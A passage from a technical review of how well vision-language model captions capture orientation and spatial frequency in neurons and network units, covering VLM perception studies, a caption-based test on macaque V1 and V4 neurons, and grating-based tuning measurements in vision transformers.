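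| People | 79.5% | – | – | 20.5% | – | – |

Targeted prompts moved the choice by only 7 to 15 points. The models can generally follow such instructions, because they almost always chose the object in the left or right half of a picture when the prompt named that half. The steering tokens worked far better than the targeted prompts, so enough information about both objects enters the model. But because the tokens act both inside the encoder and as extra input to the language model, their success doesn't show where the information normally gets lost. At the best layer of any model, a linear probe identified the objects in the two frequency bands at most 72% of the time, compared with 96% to 99% for objects in the two halves of a picture. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be that the ordinary image vectors hold frequency-specific content in a form that is hard to use.

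The test is rather coarse for captions of stripe units. Gavrikov and colleagues put the boundary between low and high frequencies at 15% of the highest frequency, which is about 34 cycles per image in their 448-pixel pictures. Stripes at 8, 16 and 32 cycles per image therefore all count as "low". The test also scores object names, so a model could correctly pick "shark" and still be unable to say how coarse the shark's outline is.

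One of their side experiments bears more directly on captioning. Gemma-4-E4B lets the user limit how many vectors represent a picture. It chose the low-frequency object 42.1% of the time with a limit of 1,120 and 80.5% with a limit of 70. A pipeline that lowers this limit to save money could lose fine stripes before the language model receives anything.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested something more basic, namely whether a model notices a pattern at all. They filtered random noise to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, varied its contrast, and asked eight open models questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" in 25 wordings. To the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c they fitted the curve

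P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

where α sets the contrast at which the curve rises and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches one half, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. Plotting sensitivity against spatial frequency gives the contrast sensitivity function. In people it peaks at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree. The pictures were meant to span 4 degrees of the visual field, so the example unit's stripes, at 16 cycles per image, would be at 4 cycles per degree and easy for a person to see.

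None of the models matched the human curve in both shape and scale. Their correlation with it ranged from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version. Changing the wording of the prompt also changed some models' results a lot. The fitted curve makes this problem worse because it assumes that a model never answers "yes" at zero contrast, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would look very sensitive.

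The sensitivity curves do seem to measure something real, since in two InternVL3 models, adding noise at the frequencies of highest sensitivity or filtering those frequencies out lowered object recognition most. But top-activating photographs usually have plenty of contrast, so the stripes will rarely be too faint for a describer to see. Captions have a more serious problem if the words "pattern" and "texture" lead to different answers about the same image.

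### What the encoder preserves

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested image encoders without any language model. They gave 45 models pairs of images, for example a Gabor patch and a plain grey field, and measured how far apart the two feature vectors F₁ and F₂ were:

S = (1/π) arccos(F₁ · F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|))

If S is 0, the encoder treats the images as the same. The researchers compared S with human data on detecting faint patterns, masking (how much harder a pattern is to see on top of another), and matching the contrast of clearly visible patterns.

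No encoder followed the human curve for faint patterns. DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images, at least responded most at intermediate frequencies, while OpenCLIP, trained on captioned images, was erratic. Both came much closer to people on masking and, roughly, on contrast matching. Cai and colleagues suggest that training does little to make encoders process faint patterns as people do, because barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds are rare in photographs, while overlapping patterns are common.

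A model that responds like people does not necessarily preserve angles. Cai and colleagues' formula for the Gabor patches varies only along the horizontal axis, so all of the stripes were vertical. *JLD* (2026) varied orientation and found that its measure of perceptual difference, built on a frozen encoder, responded less to fine oblique gratings than to fine horizontal and vertical ones. People show the same "oblique effect". The encoder's raw early features did not show this effect, which suggests that the early layers represent oblique stripes well enough and that the disadvantage arises later.

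Probes test this more directly for angles. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 68 drawings of a slanted line. The probes recovered the line's angle from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from March 2025, with an average error of 2.2 degrees. The error was 2.4 degrees after the step that passes the vectors to the language model. An error that size would lower the example unit's response by about 1% of its peak. So the encoder doesn't discard orientation in simple drawings, though a single line on a plain background is an easier case than a photograph of a street, which has edges at many angles.

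### Accurate vectors and wrong answers

The same Qwen model did poorly on the Watanabe illusion, in which a short line slanted at 23.5 degrees points at the top dot in a column of 11. When people were asked which dot the line would hit, their average answer fell between the fourth and fifth dots. All five models tested, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, erred in the same direction, and only 2 of their 299 answers were correct. Qwen's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top, while a probe on its encoder was off by about 0.7.

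Watanabe and colleagues also looked at which digit ranked highest in each layer of the language model. The correct answer, "1", led in the middle layers, and "5" replaced it near the end. The study used only one picture, so although the language model seems to have overwritten a correct reading, "1" might have led for reasons unrelated to the line. The researchers recommend testing a picture in which the line points to a middle dot, which would help settle this. Telling the model about the illusion, asking it to ignore prior knowledge and making it reason step by step had no clear effect. The human errors show that extending a line to a distant target is also harder than naming its angle.

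*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence of the same kind, though for slant in depth. Its images show two flat surfaces covered in polka dots and joined in a fold, like an open book. The only clue to the slant is how the dots change in size and shape. Models had to give the slant in degrees, and most of their answers fell on a few values, typically 0, 45 and −45, whatever the image showed. Rewording the prompt and adding solved examples didn't help.

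A linear probe could recover the slant from the image vectors given to the language model, with an average error of 10 to 15 degrees in three open models. The probe's estimates varied smoothly from image to image. When Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model on 2,000 labelled images, the model's average error fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, although its answers still formed small clusters. So the language model can learn to report the slant, but ordinary training hadn't taught it to.

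Zhang and colleagues also tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which did no better. No model's answers explained more than 16% of the variation in true slant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45 for 301 of 400 images. Slant in depth is harder to judge than the tilt of stripes on a page, so errors in captions are probably smaller. But captions could well show the same tendency toward round numbers, so "stripes at 45 degrees" may describe the true angle or may just be a default answer.

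### Describing one image and comparing many

A caption conveys a property only if the model mentions it without being asked about it. Gavrikov and colleagues asked for one-sentence captions of their combined pictures. When the two objects stood side by side, the captions mentioned at least 92% of them on average. When the objects were mixed by colour channel or by frequency content, the average was between 38% and 75%. The models rarely mentioned objects that weren't there. Omission alone doesn't explain the gap, however, because the models also didn't reliably answer targeted questions about the frequency bands. None of these experiments measured pure omission, which would require comparing how often a model states an angle correctly when asked with how often it includes that angle in a free caption.

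Explaining a unit also requires the describer to find what several images share. Suppose the top images of the example unit are a fence, a striped shirt, a staircase and a dozen others. The describer has to find the relevant stripes in each image, estimate their angle, keep the estimates separate and detect that they cluster around 30 degrees while the objects, colours and backgrounds vary. It also has to process much more input, since InternVL3.5-8B represents each of Gavrikov and colleagues' pictures with 256 vectors, and 15 pictures take up 3,840. Object names are easier to compare across images than angles, because a name like "fence" can recur exactly, while the angles will only be close to each other, such as 24, 33 and 37 degrees.

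Gavrikov and colleagues gave models five solved examples that all followed one rule, such as choosing the object in the low frequencies, and asked them to state the rule. The models named the frequency rule at most 5% of the time and mostly gave answers like "the most prominent object". The difficulty of handling several images doesn't fully explain this failure, because the models often recognised rules about position. They were also told that a rule existed, which is more help than a describer gets if the prompt only asks what some photographs have in common.

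Some pipelines therefore caption each image separately and have a language model compare the texts. The vision model then only has to describe one image at a time, and language models are good at finding a theme in 15 sentences. But the comparison can only use what the captions contain. If the captions are "a wooden fence", "a man in a striped shirt" and "a staircase", the language model may identify "repeated stripes" but can't recover their angle.

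Asking for an angle in every caption would help if the errors were independent. With a typical error of 20 degrees per image, the average over 15 images would be off by about 5 degrees. But if the model answers "45 degrees" for most images, the average will be close to 45 no matter how many images the pipeline uses.

### Expected errors in captions of low-level units

A caption for a stripe or edge unit should usually be right about whether lines are present, and it should be more accurate for horizontal and vertical lines than for angles in between. If a caption for the example unit mentions an angle, it will most likely say "diagonal" or "45 degrees". A model that confuses mirror images might mix up rising and falling diagonals half the time. Gratings drawn from its captions would then produce on average about 34% of the unit's peak response, half of what the correct diagonal produces.

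Vision-language models probably see spatial frequency less well than orientation. Captions are likely to leave out spatial frequency, and whether a model calls a pattern "fine" or "coarse" could depend on the crop, the resolution, and the number of vectors per image.

These errors should also produce a pattern across many units. If a layer's preferred angles are spread evenly but the angles in the captions cluster at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the clusters come from the describer. Generating the captions again wouldn't remove them. Researchers could detect this bias before captioning any units by showing the describer gratings at known angles, with the same interface and prompt.

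## A test of captions on macaque visual neurons

Lad and colleagues tested captions on 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. Their main result looks much better than the weaknesses of vision-language models would suggest. Images generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of the neurons in both areas above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. V1 is the more informative area because decades of grating experiments have shown what its cells respond to. To tell whether the descriptions contained the cells' preferred orientations, we need to examine the steps between the description and the score.

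### From photographs to a description and back

Lad and colleagues used the digital twins to predict every neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They first gave all the photographs the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, so differences in contrast couldn't distort the ranking by predicted response, as they can with most top-activating images.

For each neuron, they kept the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses. They also kept the 15 with the lowest, but only if the neuron was active enough for suppression to show. They counted a neuron as active enough if its responses to all the photographs had a skewness below 2 (high skewness means that a few images excite the neuron strongly and most barely affect it). They found that 343 V1 and 166 V4 neurons met this criterion.

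Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then described each photograph in a paragraph detailed enough to redraw it from. Its instructions were to give exact shades, proportions and the "precise orientation" of objects. As a check, the image generator Imagen 4.0 redrew photographs from their captions. Measured with the DINOv3 encoder, the new pictures were more similar to their originals than to unrelated photographs. A picture with a fence at the wrong angle would probably still pass this check.

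Next, Gemini read the 15 captions without the pictures and condensed them into one paragraph, the "semantic hypothesis". The instructions for this step include orientation among the spatial properties to cover, but they require numbers only in a sentence about size and position. They also list scale as an example of something that might not matter to a neuron. The sample paragraph Gemini has to imitate describes a dark object on a pale background and gives no angle.

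To test a hypothesis, Gemini turned it into 15 picture descriptions and Imagen drew one image from each. The instructions require orientation and scale to be described in "natural language (not numbers or coordinates)". Even if the hypothesis for the example unit of the earlier sections (30 degrees, 16 cycles per image, half-width 20 degrees) contained "30 degrees", the number would not reach Imagen unless Gemini did not follow the instructions. The instructions also require Gemini to use the smallest size in any range in the hypothesis, which could make stripes finer than the neuron prefers.

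Finally, a program rotated, shifted and rescaled each image and kept the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest for a suppressive hypothesis. The digital twin predicted all the responses, and no monkey saw the new images.

### The main results

The table shows the percentage of neurons whose images reached the top part of the response range, or the bottom part for suppressive hypotheses. The random photographs went through the same search over rotation, position and scale.

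| | Neurons | Extreme 10% | Extreme 5% | Extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, exciting hypotheses | 438 | 98.4% | 96.1% | 80.6% |
| V1, random photographs | 438 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| V4, exciting hypotheses | 205 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| V4, random photographs | 205 | 33.2% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppressive hypotheses | 343 | 59.5% | 56.6% | 47.8% |
| V1, random photographs | 343 | 43.8% | 23.5% | 4.0% |
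| V4, suppressive hypotheses | 166 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 78.9% |
| V4, random photographs | 166 | 45.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Results for V1 and V4 are almost equal for excitatory hypotheses, even at the strictest threshold, but V1 is far behind for suppressive ones. About 60% of V1 neurons reach the lowest tenth of responses, and four in five of those also reach the lowest hundredth, the same ratio as in V4. So when a suppressive hypothesis works in V1, it works as well as in V4, but for about 40% of V1 neurons it doesn't bring responses down even to the lowest tenth.

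Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A V1 neuron may be suppressed in many different ways, and a paragraph that merges them may describe none of them well. Alternatively, words and image generators may be too imprecise about orientation and spatial frequency. But the researchers note that imprecision should do less harm on the suppressive side, because many more images suppress a neuron than excite it. The results show the opposite, so imprecision alone is unlikely to be the cause.

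### What the rotation search supplies

The search covers rotations from 0 to 360 degrees, shifts of up to 1.5% of the image along each axis, and scalings between 0.9 and 1.1. These transformations change the properties of stripes that words describe worst. Rotating a set of stripes changes their orientation, rescaling changes their spatial frequency, and shifting changes their phase.

Suppose the hypothesis for the example unit is only "stripes", and Imagen draws them horizontally, 30 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation. The picture produces 23% of the unit's peak response. The search then rotates it by 30 degrees, and the response rises to the peak. A hypothesis with the right angle, or one that was wrong by 90 degrees, would have ended at the same score, so the final score can't be used to distinguish a precise description of orientation from one that gives no angle. Lad and colleagues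 write that they needed all the rotations because the image generator has "no mechanism to generate stimuli at a neuron's preferred orientation".

The search helps much less with spatial frequency, because it changes the image's size by only 10% either way. Stripes at 8 cycles per image, half the preferred number, also produce 23% of the example unit's peak, and shrinking the image to 0.9 of its size raises this only to about 32%, so the search can't correct a description that gets spatial frequency wrong by a factor of two. The high pass rate in V1 is therefore some evidence that the images had suitable spatial frequencies. The evidence is weaker than it would be with gratings, because a single sharp edge contains a wide range of spatial frequencies and can excite both cells that prefer fine patterns and cells that prefer coarse ones, provided its angle is right.

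The shifts are also small, but a shift of 1.5% of the image is about a quarter of a cycle for the example unit, which is enough to correct much of a phase error.

The responses before the search would show how well the words worked alone. Lad and colleagues plot these responses, but their table gives percentages only from after the search. In V4, the unrotated images already produced extreme responses, and the search pushed them further. In V1, the search added less. They take this smaller gain as a sign that language is a coarse tool for V1 features.

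That interpretation is hard to follow. If the descriptions had lost the orientations, rotation should have helped more in V1 than in V4, where the researchers found that selectivity generally depended less on orientation. A small gain from rotation could even mean that the descriptions conveyed orientation fairly well. It could also occur because the 15 pictures contained edges at many angles, some of them correct by chance, or because images that already rank near the top have little room to rise.

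### How much the 95th percentile demands

The hypothesis came from the top 15 of 1.2 million photographs, a far smaller set than the top 5% (60,000) or even the top 1% (12,000).

How far a passing response can fall below the top ones depends on the neuron. As an illustration, suppose that its responses follow an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of exactly 2 and so lies on the researchers' dividing line. The response that a fraction p of the photographs exceed is then

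r(p) = mean response × ln(1/p)

The 95th percentile is ln 20, or about 3.0, times the mean. The response to the photograph in 15th place is ln 80,000, or about 11.3, times the mean. An image can therefore pass the 95th percentile with 27% of the response to the 15th-place photograph, and the 99th percentile with 41%.

The 95th-percentile threshold allows large errors in orientation. If we take the response to the 15th-best photograph as the peak of the tuning curve, the example unit would pass with stripes 28 degrees away from its preferred orientation. The median macaque V1 cell, with a half-width of about 34 degrees, would pass with stripes 51 degrees away. For such a cell, a caption with "horizontal" in place of the correct "diagonal" would pass without any rotation search.

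Many V1 cells are less selective still. Ringach and colleagues also measured the circular variance of their 308 cells, which is 0 for a cell that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a cell that responds equally to all. The median was 0.61, which they describe as typical of a cell that is not very selective. They found weakly tuned cells in every layer of V1. An image with an edge at almost any angle can rank high for those cells.

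Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the same tail of the distribution is a weaker result than matching the original 15 photographs. As a next step, they propose comparing the two sets of responses directly. This would be easy because the twin has already predicted both.

### What the random photographs rule out

The control with random photographs answers the objection that turning and shifting any picture until the neuron responds is enough to pass. It doesn't show how specific a description has to be. Most random photographs don't fill a receptive field with clean, high-contrast edges, but pictures generated from only the description "high-contrast parallel edges" would. After rotation, those pictures might excite a large share of V1 neurons.

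A more informative control would test each V1 neuron with images made from another V1 neuron's hypothesis, followed by the same search. If these images passed nearly as often as those made from the neuron's own hypothesis, the hypotheses would contain little beyond what is true of V1 cells in general. Contrast also needs controlling, because higher-contrast images have an advantage and the researchers describe equalising contrast in the screened photographs but not in the generated images.

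The control's reported scores of 8.1% and 8.8% are also puzzling. According to the heading of the results table, a neuron's score comes from its best generated image, which means the best of 15. A random photograph has a 5% chance of passing the 95th percentile by definition, so the best of 15 would pass for 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of neurons before any rotation, and the search should only raise that share. The reported figures therefore can't be based on the best of 15 images.

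Both columns of the table may actually be medians over a neuron's images, since the researchers plot medians in the accompanying figure. If so, the comparison is fair and the result is stronger than the heading implies. But if they compared the best of 15 generated images with a typical random photograph, the baseline is much too low.

As a rough estimate, if turning a photograph through all angles counts as three independent tries, the best of 15 random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for about 90% of V1 neurons and the 99th for about 36%. The 96.1% would then be unremarkable, but the 80.6% at the 99th percentile would still be well above the baseline. Running the code would settle the question, but the project page of Lad and colleagues lists the code as "coming soon".

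### Where the V1 detail disappears

The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to test whether neurons with similar responses get similar descriptions. They first gave each neuron a vector, such as the average text embedding of the captions of its top photographs (a text embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together). They then correlated the vectors of every pair of neurons, which gave 95,703 similarities for the 438 V1 neurons. They repeated this with a different kind of vector, such as the average response of the whole recorded population to those same top photographs. The alignment is the correlation between the two lists of similarities. It is 1 if both kinds of vector arrange the neurons in the same way and about 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

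The table shows how well each stage of the pipeline aligned with the neural activity that the original photographs evoked. When the researchers shuffled the neurons' labels, the alignment stayed below about 0.03 in 95% of cases.

| Stage | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, as DINOv3 embeddings | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Captions of the photographs | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Condensed hypotheses | 0.23 | 0.36 |
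| Regenerated images, as DINOv3 embeddings | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Neural responses to the regenerated images | 0.25 | 0.49 |

In V1, alignment falls by 0.11 from the photographs to the captions and by another 0.28 when Gemini condenses the captions. In V4, alignment falls by 0.16 from the photographs to the captions, and condensing them doesn't lower it further. On these numbers, captioning is a smaller problem for V1 than condensing.

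The prompts make this plausible. The captioning prompt requires precise orientation, but the condensing prompt, which the researchers developed on V4 neurons, requires numbers only for size and position. A summary such as "high-contrast linear edges" can fit every caption and still omit the angles in the captions.

The drop from 0.51 to 0.23 may not be due entirely to lost orientations, however. Two V1 neurons with similar tuning probably share some of their top photographs, and a shared photograph has the same caption for both. If both neurons have the same picture of a zebra among their top images, their caption vectors move closer together because both contain the zebra, whether or not the caption mentions the angle of its stripes. Some of the captions' 0.51 may therefore reflect shared objects, which the hypothesis correctly omits. Leaving out pairs of neurons with photographs in common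 would show how large this effect is.

To avoid circular results, Lad and colleagues used 7 of each neuron's 15 photographs to order the neurons and the other 8 to compute the similarities. This split makes the plotted matrices more trustworthy, but the order of the neurons has no effect on a correlation over all pairs. Two neurons can also still share a photograph among their 8.

Each caption vector also averages eight texts, which evens out chance differences in wording, while each hypothesis vector comes from only one. This had no visible effect in V4. But V1 hypotheses may use the same few terms for edges, contrast and background, and so resemble each other more. Chance differences in wording would then hide more of the real differences between neurons.

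The embedding model may also fail to distinguish numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, and a model passed if it placed the right answer closer to the question. The average accuracy was 54%, where chance is 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 55% on two-digit whole numbers, the form that most angles take. Deng and colleagues did not test the model that Lad and colleagues used, which is from the same family but much smaller.

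So "stripes at 30 degrees" and "stripes at 60 degrees" might have almost the same embedding. The comparison is imperfect, because the financial questions require understanding "over" and "under" as well as the numbers. The same model also embedded the captions, so a weakness with numbers could explain the drop only if the captions mostly described orientation in words and the hypotheses mostly used numerals.

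The regenerated images provide direct evidence that the embeddings miss some of the information in the hypotheses. In V1, the images align with neural activity at 0.34, compared with 0.23 for the hypotheses they came from. The only information Imagen had about a neuron was text derived from its hypothesis, so any information about the neuron in the images must have been in that text. The 0.23 therefore probably understates how much information the hypotheses contain.

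In the last row of the table, neural responses to the regenerated images align with the original activity at 0.49 in V4, higher than for the text, but at 0.25 in V1. The V1 alignment is also lower than the 0.34 for DINOv3 embeddings. Drawings with the right texture at the wrong angle would produce this gap, because V1 cells are sensitive to exact angle and position, while DINOv3 embeddings are probably more tolerant.

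The researchers don't mention a rotation search in this part of the study, which may be why V1 does so well in the percentile test and so poorly here. The result doesn't show which step failed. Gemini may have left the angle out of the hypothesis, the rule against numbers may have removed it from the picture description, or Imagen may have failed to render it. Lad and colleagues also leave open whether the bottleneck is language itself or the current models.

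### The researchers' own caveats

The most obvious limit is the lack of new recordings, and Lad and colleagues call tests in living animals an essential next step. They defend the digital twins by noting that they kept only neurons whose responses the twins predict well, and that earlier experiments in animals had confirmed the predictions of similar twins. For the earlier experiments they cite *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, which modelled more than 1,200 neurons, though one of its reviewers pointed out that the closed-loop analysis covered only 55. That study concerned V4, and its images came from optimising the predicted response rather than from descriptions, so it supports the use of twins in general more than it supports the V1 results.

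A second concern is that all the models have seen similar pictures. The screened photographs come from ImageNet, the V4 twin builds on a network trained on similar images, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with ImageNet. A feature common in such photographs will be easy to caption, draw and model, which could inflate the scores. Lad and colleagues reply that random ImageNet photographs pass through the same twin and do much worse. This is only a partial answer, because the random photographs never pass through Gemini or Imagen. They also say that their results are conditional on ImageNet-like pictures until someone repeats the test with other kinds, such as scientific images or drawings, and with twins trained on different data.

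They also refined the prompts over several rounds but didn't measure how much the results depend on the wording. They did this on V4 neurons that they left out of the main analysis, so the prompts weren't fitted to the neurons behind the reported V4 scores. But they didn't adapt the prompts to V1. Asking for an angle in degrees might improve the V1 hypotheses with almost no extra work.

### Comparing the stated angle with the tuning curve

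Lad and colleagues treat V1 as a test with a known answer. They gave the pipeline no information about visual neuroscience, yet its hypotheses for V1 mention oriented edges, spatial frequency and contrast polarity. These are the right terms for the area, though Gemini's training data presumably included descriptions of such neurons, and the prompt identifies its subject as a neuron in a vision model. The hypotheses could still give the wrong values for individual cells. Neither the main text nor the appendix compares an orientation stated in a hypothesis with the neuron's measured preference.

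Such a comparison would start by showing gratings to the digital twins. It could reasonably follow the procedure of Ringach and colleagues, who rotated the grating in steps of 15 or 20 degrees at each cell's preferred spatial frequency and always showed at least two cycles. The orientation score should exclude cells with hardly any orientation tuning.

A person or program that has seen only the hypothesis would then write down an orientation and a spatial frequency. If the hypothesis gives no angle, the orientation stays blank and counts as a guess. The experimenter draws a grating from these values and shows it to the twin without rotating or rescaling it. The experimenter can average over phase, because the hypothesis didn't have to specify it.

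Guessing would give an average orientation error of 45 degrees. The response to the grating, as a share of the peak, shows how much the error matters to the cell:

| Angle of the grating | Half-width 20° | Half-width 34° |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 44% |
| Nearest of horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals | 77% | 90% |
| Correct | 100% | 100% |

These averages assume von Mises tuning curves without a floor, and the right-hand column corresponds to the median macaque V1 cell. For either kind of cell, hypotheses that give no useful angle would be easy to distinguish from those that at least choose the right one of the four everyday terms. Distinguishing hypotheses that use these terms from those that give exact angles would be easier in the sharply tuned cells.

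A simpler check can use the existing pictures. For each one, the search has already found the rotation that excites the neuron most. These rotations should cluster around 0 and 180 degrees if the pictures were generated at roughly the right angle, and should be spread evenly if the angle was lost. Lad and colleagues don't report the rotations.

The rotations would show that information was lost, but not at which step. To find the step, the person who reads an angle from the hypothesis should also read one from the 15 original captions. If the angle from the captions is close to the cell's preference and the angle from the hypothesis isn't, condensing the captions into the hypothesis caused the loss, and a better prompt might be enough to fix it.

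## Measuring tuning with controlled patterns

An experimenter can measure a unit's preferred orientation without words by running the same grating experiments that physiologists run on cells. These experiments are faster on a network, and every repeat gives the same result. They provide the unit's preferred angle and spatial frequency, its tuning width and a selectivity score. In August 2026, Mohan and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure for vision transformers and called it IRIS.

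### The gratings and the units

The IRIS set has 720 gratings, one for each combination of 36 orientations (in steps of 5 degrees), four phases and five spatial frequencies. Each grating fades out towards its edges, and all have the same contrast.

The spatial frequencies start at 1 cycle per image. The upper limit depends on the transformer's patch size and is about 5 or 6 cycles per image for the usual patches of 14 or 16 pixels. The limit is low because finer stripes, sampled once per patch, can be indistinguishable from coarser ones. The example unit of the earlier sections responds most strongly to 16 cycles per image. If it only multiplies and adds, the finest IRIS grating would drive it to about 10% of its peak response. Its measured half-width would also be about 33 degrees instead of 20, because coarse stripes separate angles less well. The widths that IRIS reports therefore apply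 to fairly coarse patterns.

Mohan and colleagues record responses at nine depths, from the network's first block to its last, and try three definitions of a unit. The simplest is a single coordinate of the activation vector that one block passes to the next. These coordinates have no special status, because rotating the vector space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's function unchanged. A neuron inside a block's feed-forward part is better defined, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The researchers use these neurons to follow individual units through training.

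They mainly use sparse autoencoder features. For each layer they test, they train a dictionary of 2,048 features on 256 photographs. They first rotate each photograph by a random angle, because photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones and the dictionary would otherwise reflect that imbalance. The sample is small, though each photograph supplies about 200 to 260 vectors.

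After averaging a unit's response over all patches, they combine the four phases:

R(θ, f) = √(¼ Σ r(θ, φ, f)²)

where the sum runs over the phases φ. Suppose a unit's response varies as the cosine of the phase. At four phases a quarter of a cycle apart, the squared responses are cos², sin², cos² and sin² of the same angle, which always add up to 2. The result no longer depends on where the light bars fall. Squaring also removes the sign, however, so in a unit that can take negative values, strong suppression counts as a strong response.

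### The orientation selectivity index

The orientation selectivity index (OSI) condenses the resulting tuning curve into one number:

OSI = |Σ R(θ) exp(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Each response is represented by an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the angle of the grating, so the arrows for perpendicular gratings point in opposite directions. The index is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by the total of their individual lengths.

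For example, a unit might have responses of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The arrows point to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The two arrows of length 0.5 point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving an arrow of length 1. Dividing this by the sum of the responses, which is 2, gives an OSI of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one orientation has an OSI of 1. The OSI is 0 if a unit responds equally to all orientations, but also if it responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes and not to diagonal ones, because those arrows cancel too.

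The example unit scores about 0.8 by this formula. The median macaque V1 cell measured by Ringach and colleagues scores 0.39, which is 1 minus its circular variance. Some laboratories use the name OSI for a simpler index. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* uses only the responses to the preferred and perpendicular orientations, dividing their difference by their sum. The unit in the worked example would score 1 by this index instead of 0.5, so an OSI is hard to interpret without its formula.

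IRIS also departs from usual practice by subtracting the curve's lowest response before computing the index. Mohan and colleagues say they do this because activations may be negative, but none are negative after the squaring step. The subtraction has a large effect on units whose lowest response is high. Responses of 100, 99.5, 99 and 99.5 become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 and score 0.5, whereas the unmodified formula gives 0.0025. The IRIS version therefore ignores the level of the lowest response, which is one of the main things a whole-curve score should capture, and its values aren't directly comparable with those for V1 cells.

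The choice of spatial frequency adds to the problem. IRIS uses the frequency with the highest OSI, even if the unit hardly responds at that frequency, rather than the unit's preferred one.

### Testing whether a unit is selective

Even a curve with no real dependence on angle will have an OSI somewhat above 0. To find how high it can get by chance, Mohan and colleagues shuffle the orientation labels many times and recompute the index each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an OSI at least as high as the real curve's, counting the real curve as one of the shuffles. They call a unit selective if p is below 0.05.

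Four orientations would be too few for this test. In the worked example, a third of the possible shuffles put the response of 0 opposite the response of 1 and also score 0.5, so the unit would fail. With 36 orientations, shuffled copies of a cosine-shaped curve rarely score above about 0.26, so the same unit would pass easily.

IRIS keeps the best of five frequencies for each unit, so it does the same with the shuffled data, shuffling the curves for all five frequencies and keeping the highest OSI. If it shuffled only the winning curve, an unselective unit with a 5% chance of passing at each frequency would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being counted as selective, assuming the frequencies were independent.

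The test shows that a curve has an orderly peak, which is a weaker finding in a network than in an animal. An animal's recorded responses vary from trial to trial, and shuffling guards against mistaking this noise for tuning. A network has no such noise, so any smooth peak passes, however shallow. *Population-level geometric filtering generates motion-coherence selectivity in the retina* applies the same index to recordings from retinal cells, with 1,000 shuffles, but also calls sites "strongly tuned" only if their OSI is above 0.3. A similar minimum, computed without the subtraction, would make the IRIS counts easier to interpret.

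### Where vision transformers keep orientation

To compare whole layers, Mohan and colleagues use representational similarity analysis, as Lad and colleagues did for descriptions and neurons. For every pair of gratings, they measure the difference between the layer's activation vectors and the difference between the gratings' orientations. The layer's representational similarity score (RSS) is the correlation between these two differences across all pairs. It is high when gratings at similar angles produce similar vectors despite differences in phase and fineness.

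The researchers compared one large model for each type of training, and in most of them RSS rose in the early layers and then fell. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images, RSS stayed high until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns to predict the next piece of an image or text, it had collapsed by about 10% of the way through. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, it was still rising at the last layer. The share of selective features followed a similar pattern, with AIMv2 losing them earliest and MAE keeping the most in its deep layers. Most selective features had half-widths between 15 and 40 degrees. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned.

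Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than data or architecture. The differences between models are large, but the models were also trained on different images. They controlled for data only among models trained to match images with captions, and one of the three models in that comparison also differed in its loss function and patch size. The objective is the most likely cause of the differences, but they haven't isolated its effect.

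Within most families, models from about 22 million to over a billion parameters had almost the same RSS curve once the researchers lined them up by relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider but have no more blocks. Mohan and colleagues infer that width changes what a layer encodes while depth preserves it, but two other families they tested contradict this. The small and base versions of DINOv2 both have 12 blocks, and the base version must be wider because it has about four times as many parameters. The same is true of DeiT III, a model trained on labelled images. The curves overlap within both families, so something else about AIMv2 is probably responsible for the differences between its curves.

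The researchers also tracked one OpenCLIP model during training. Its early layers became selective soon after training began, while its deep layers gradually lost selectivity.

In the later layers of AIMv2, where RSS falls, differences in orientation no longer dominate the differences between activation vectors, but the activations still encode the angle. A linear readout recovered more than 95% of the variation in orientation from every layer of every model, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 degrees or less. Even a late layer could therefore, in principle, supply the angle that a caption leaves out.

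### Does the orientation curve predict performance?

Mohan and colleagues argue that the shape of the RSS curve predicts how useful a network is for other tasks. They froze six large models and trained a small readout for each of nine tasks. They then rescaled the results so that the worst model on each task got 0 and the best got 1, and averaged over tasks to get a pooled score.

| Model | Pooled score | Tasks on which it was best | Tasks on which it was worst |
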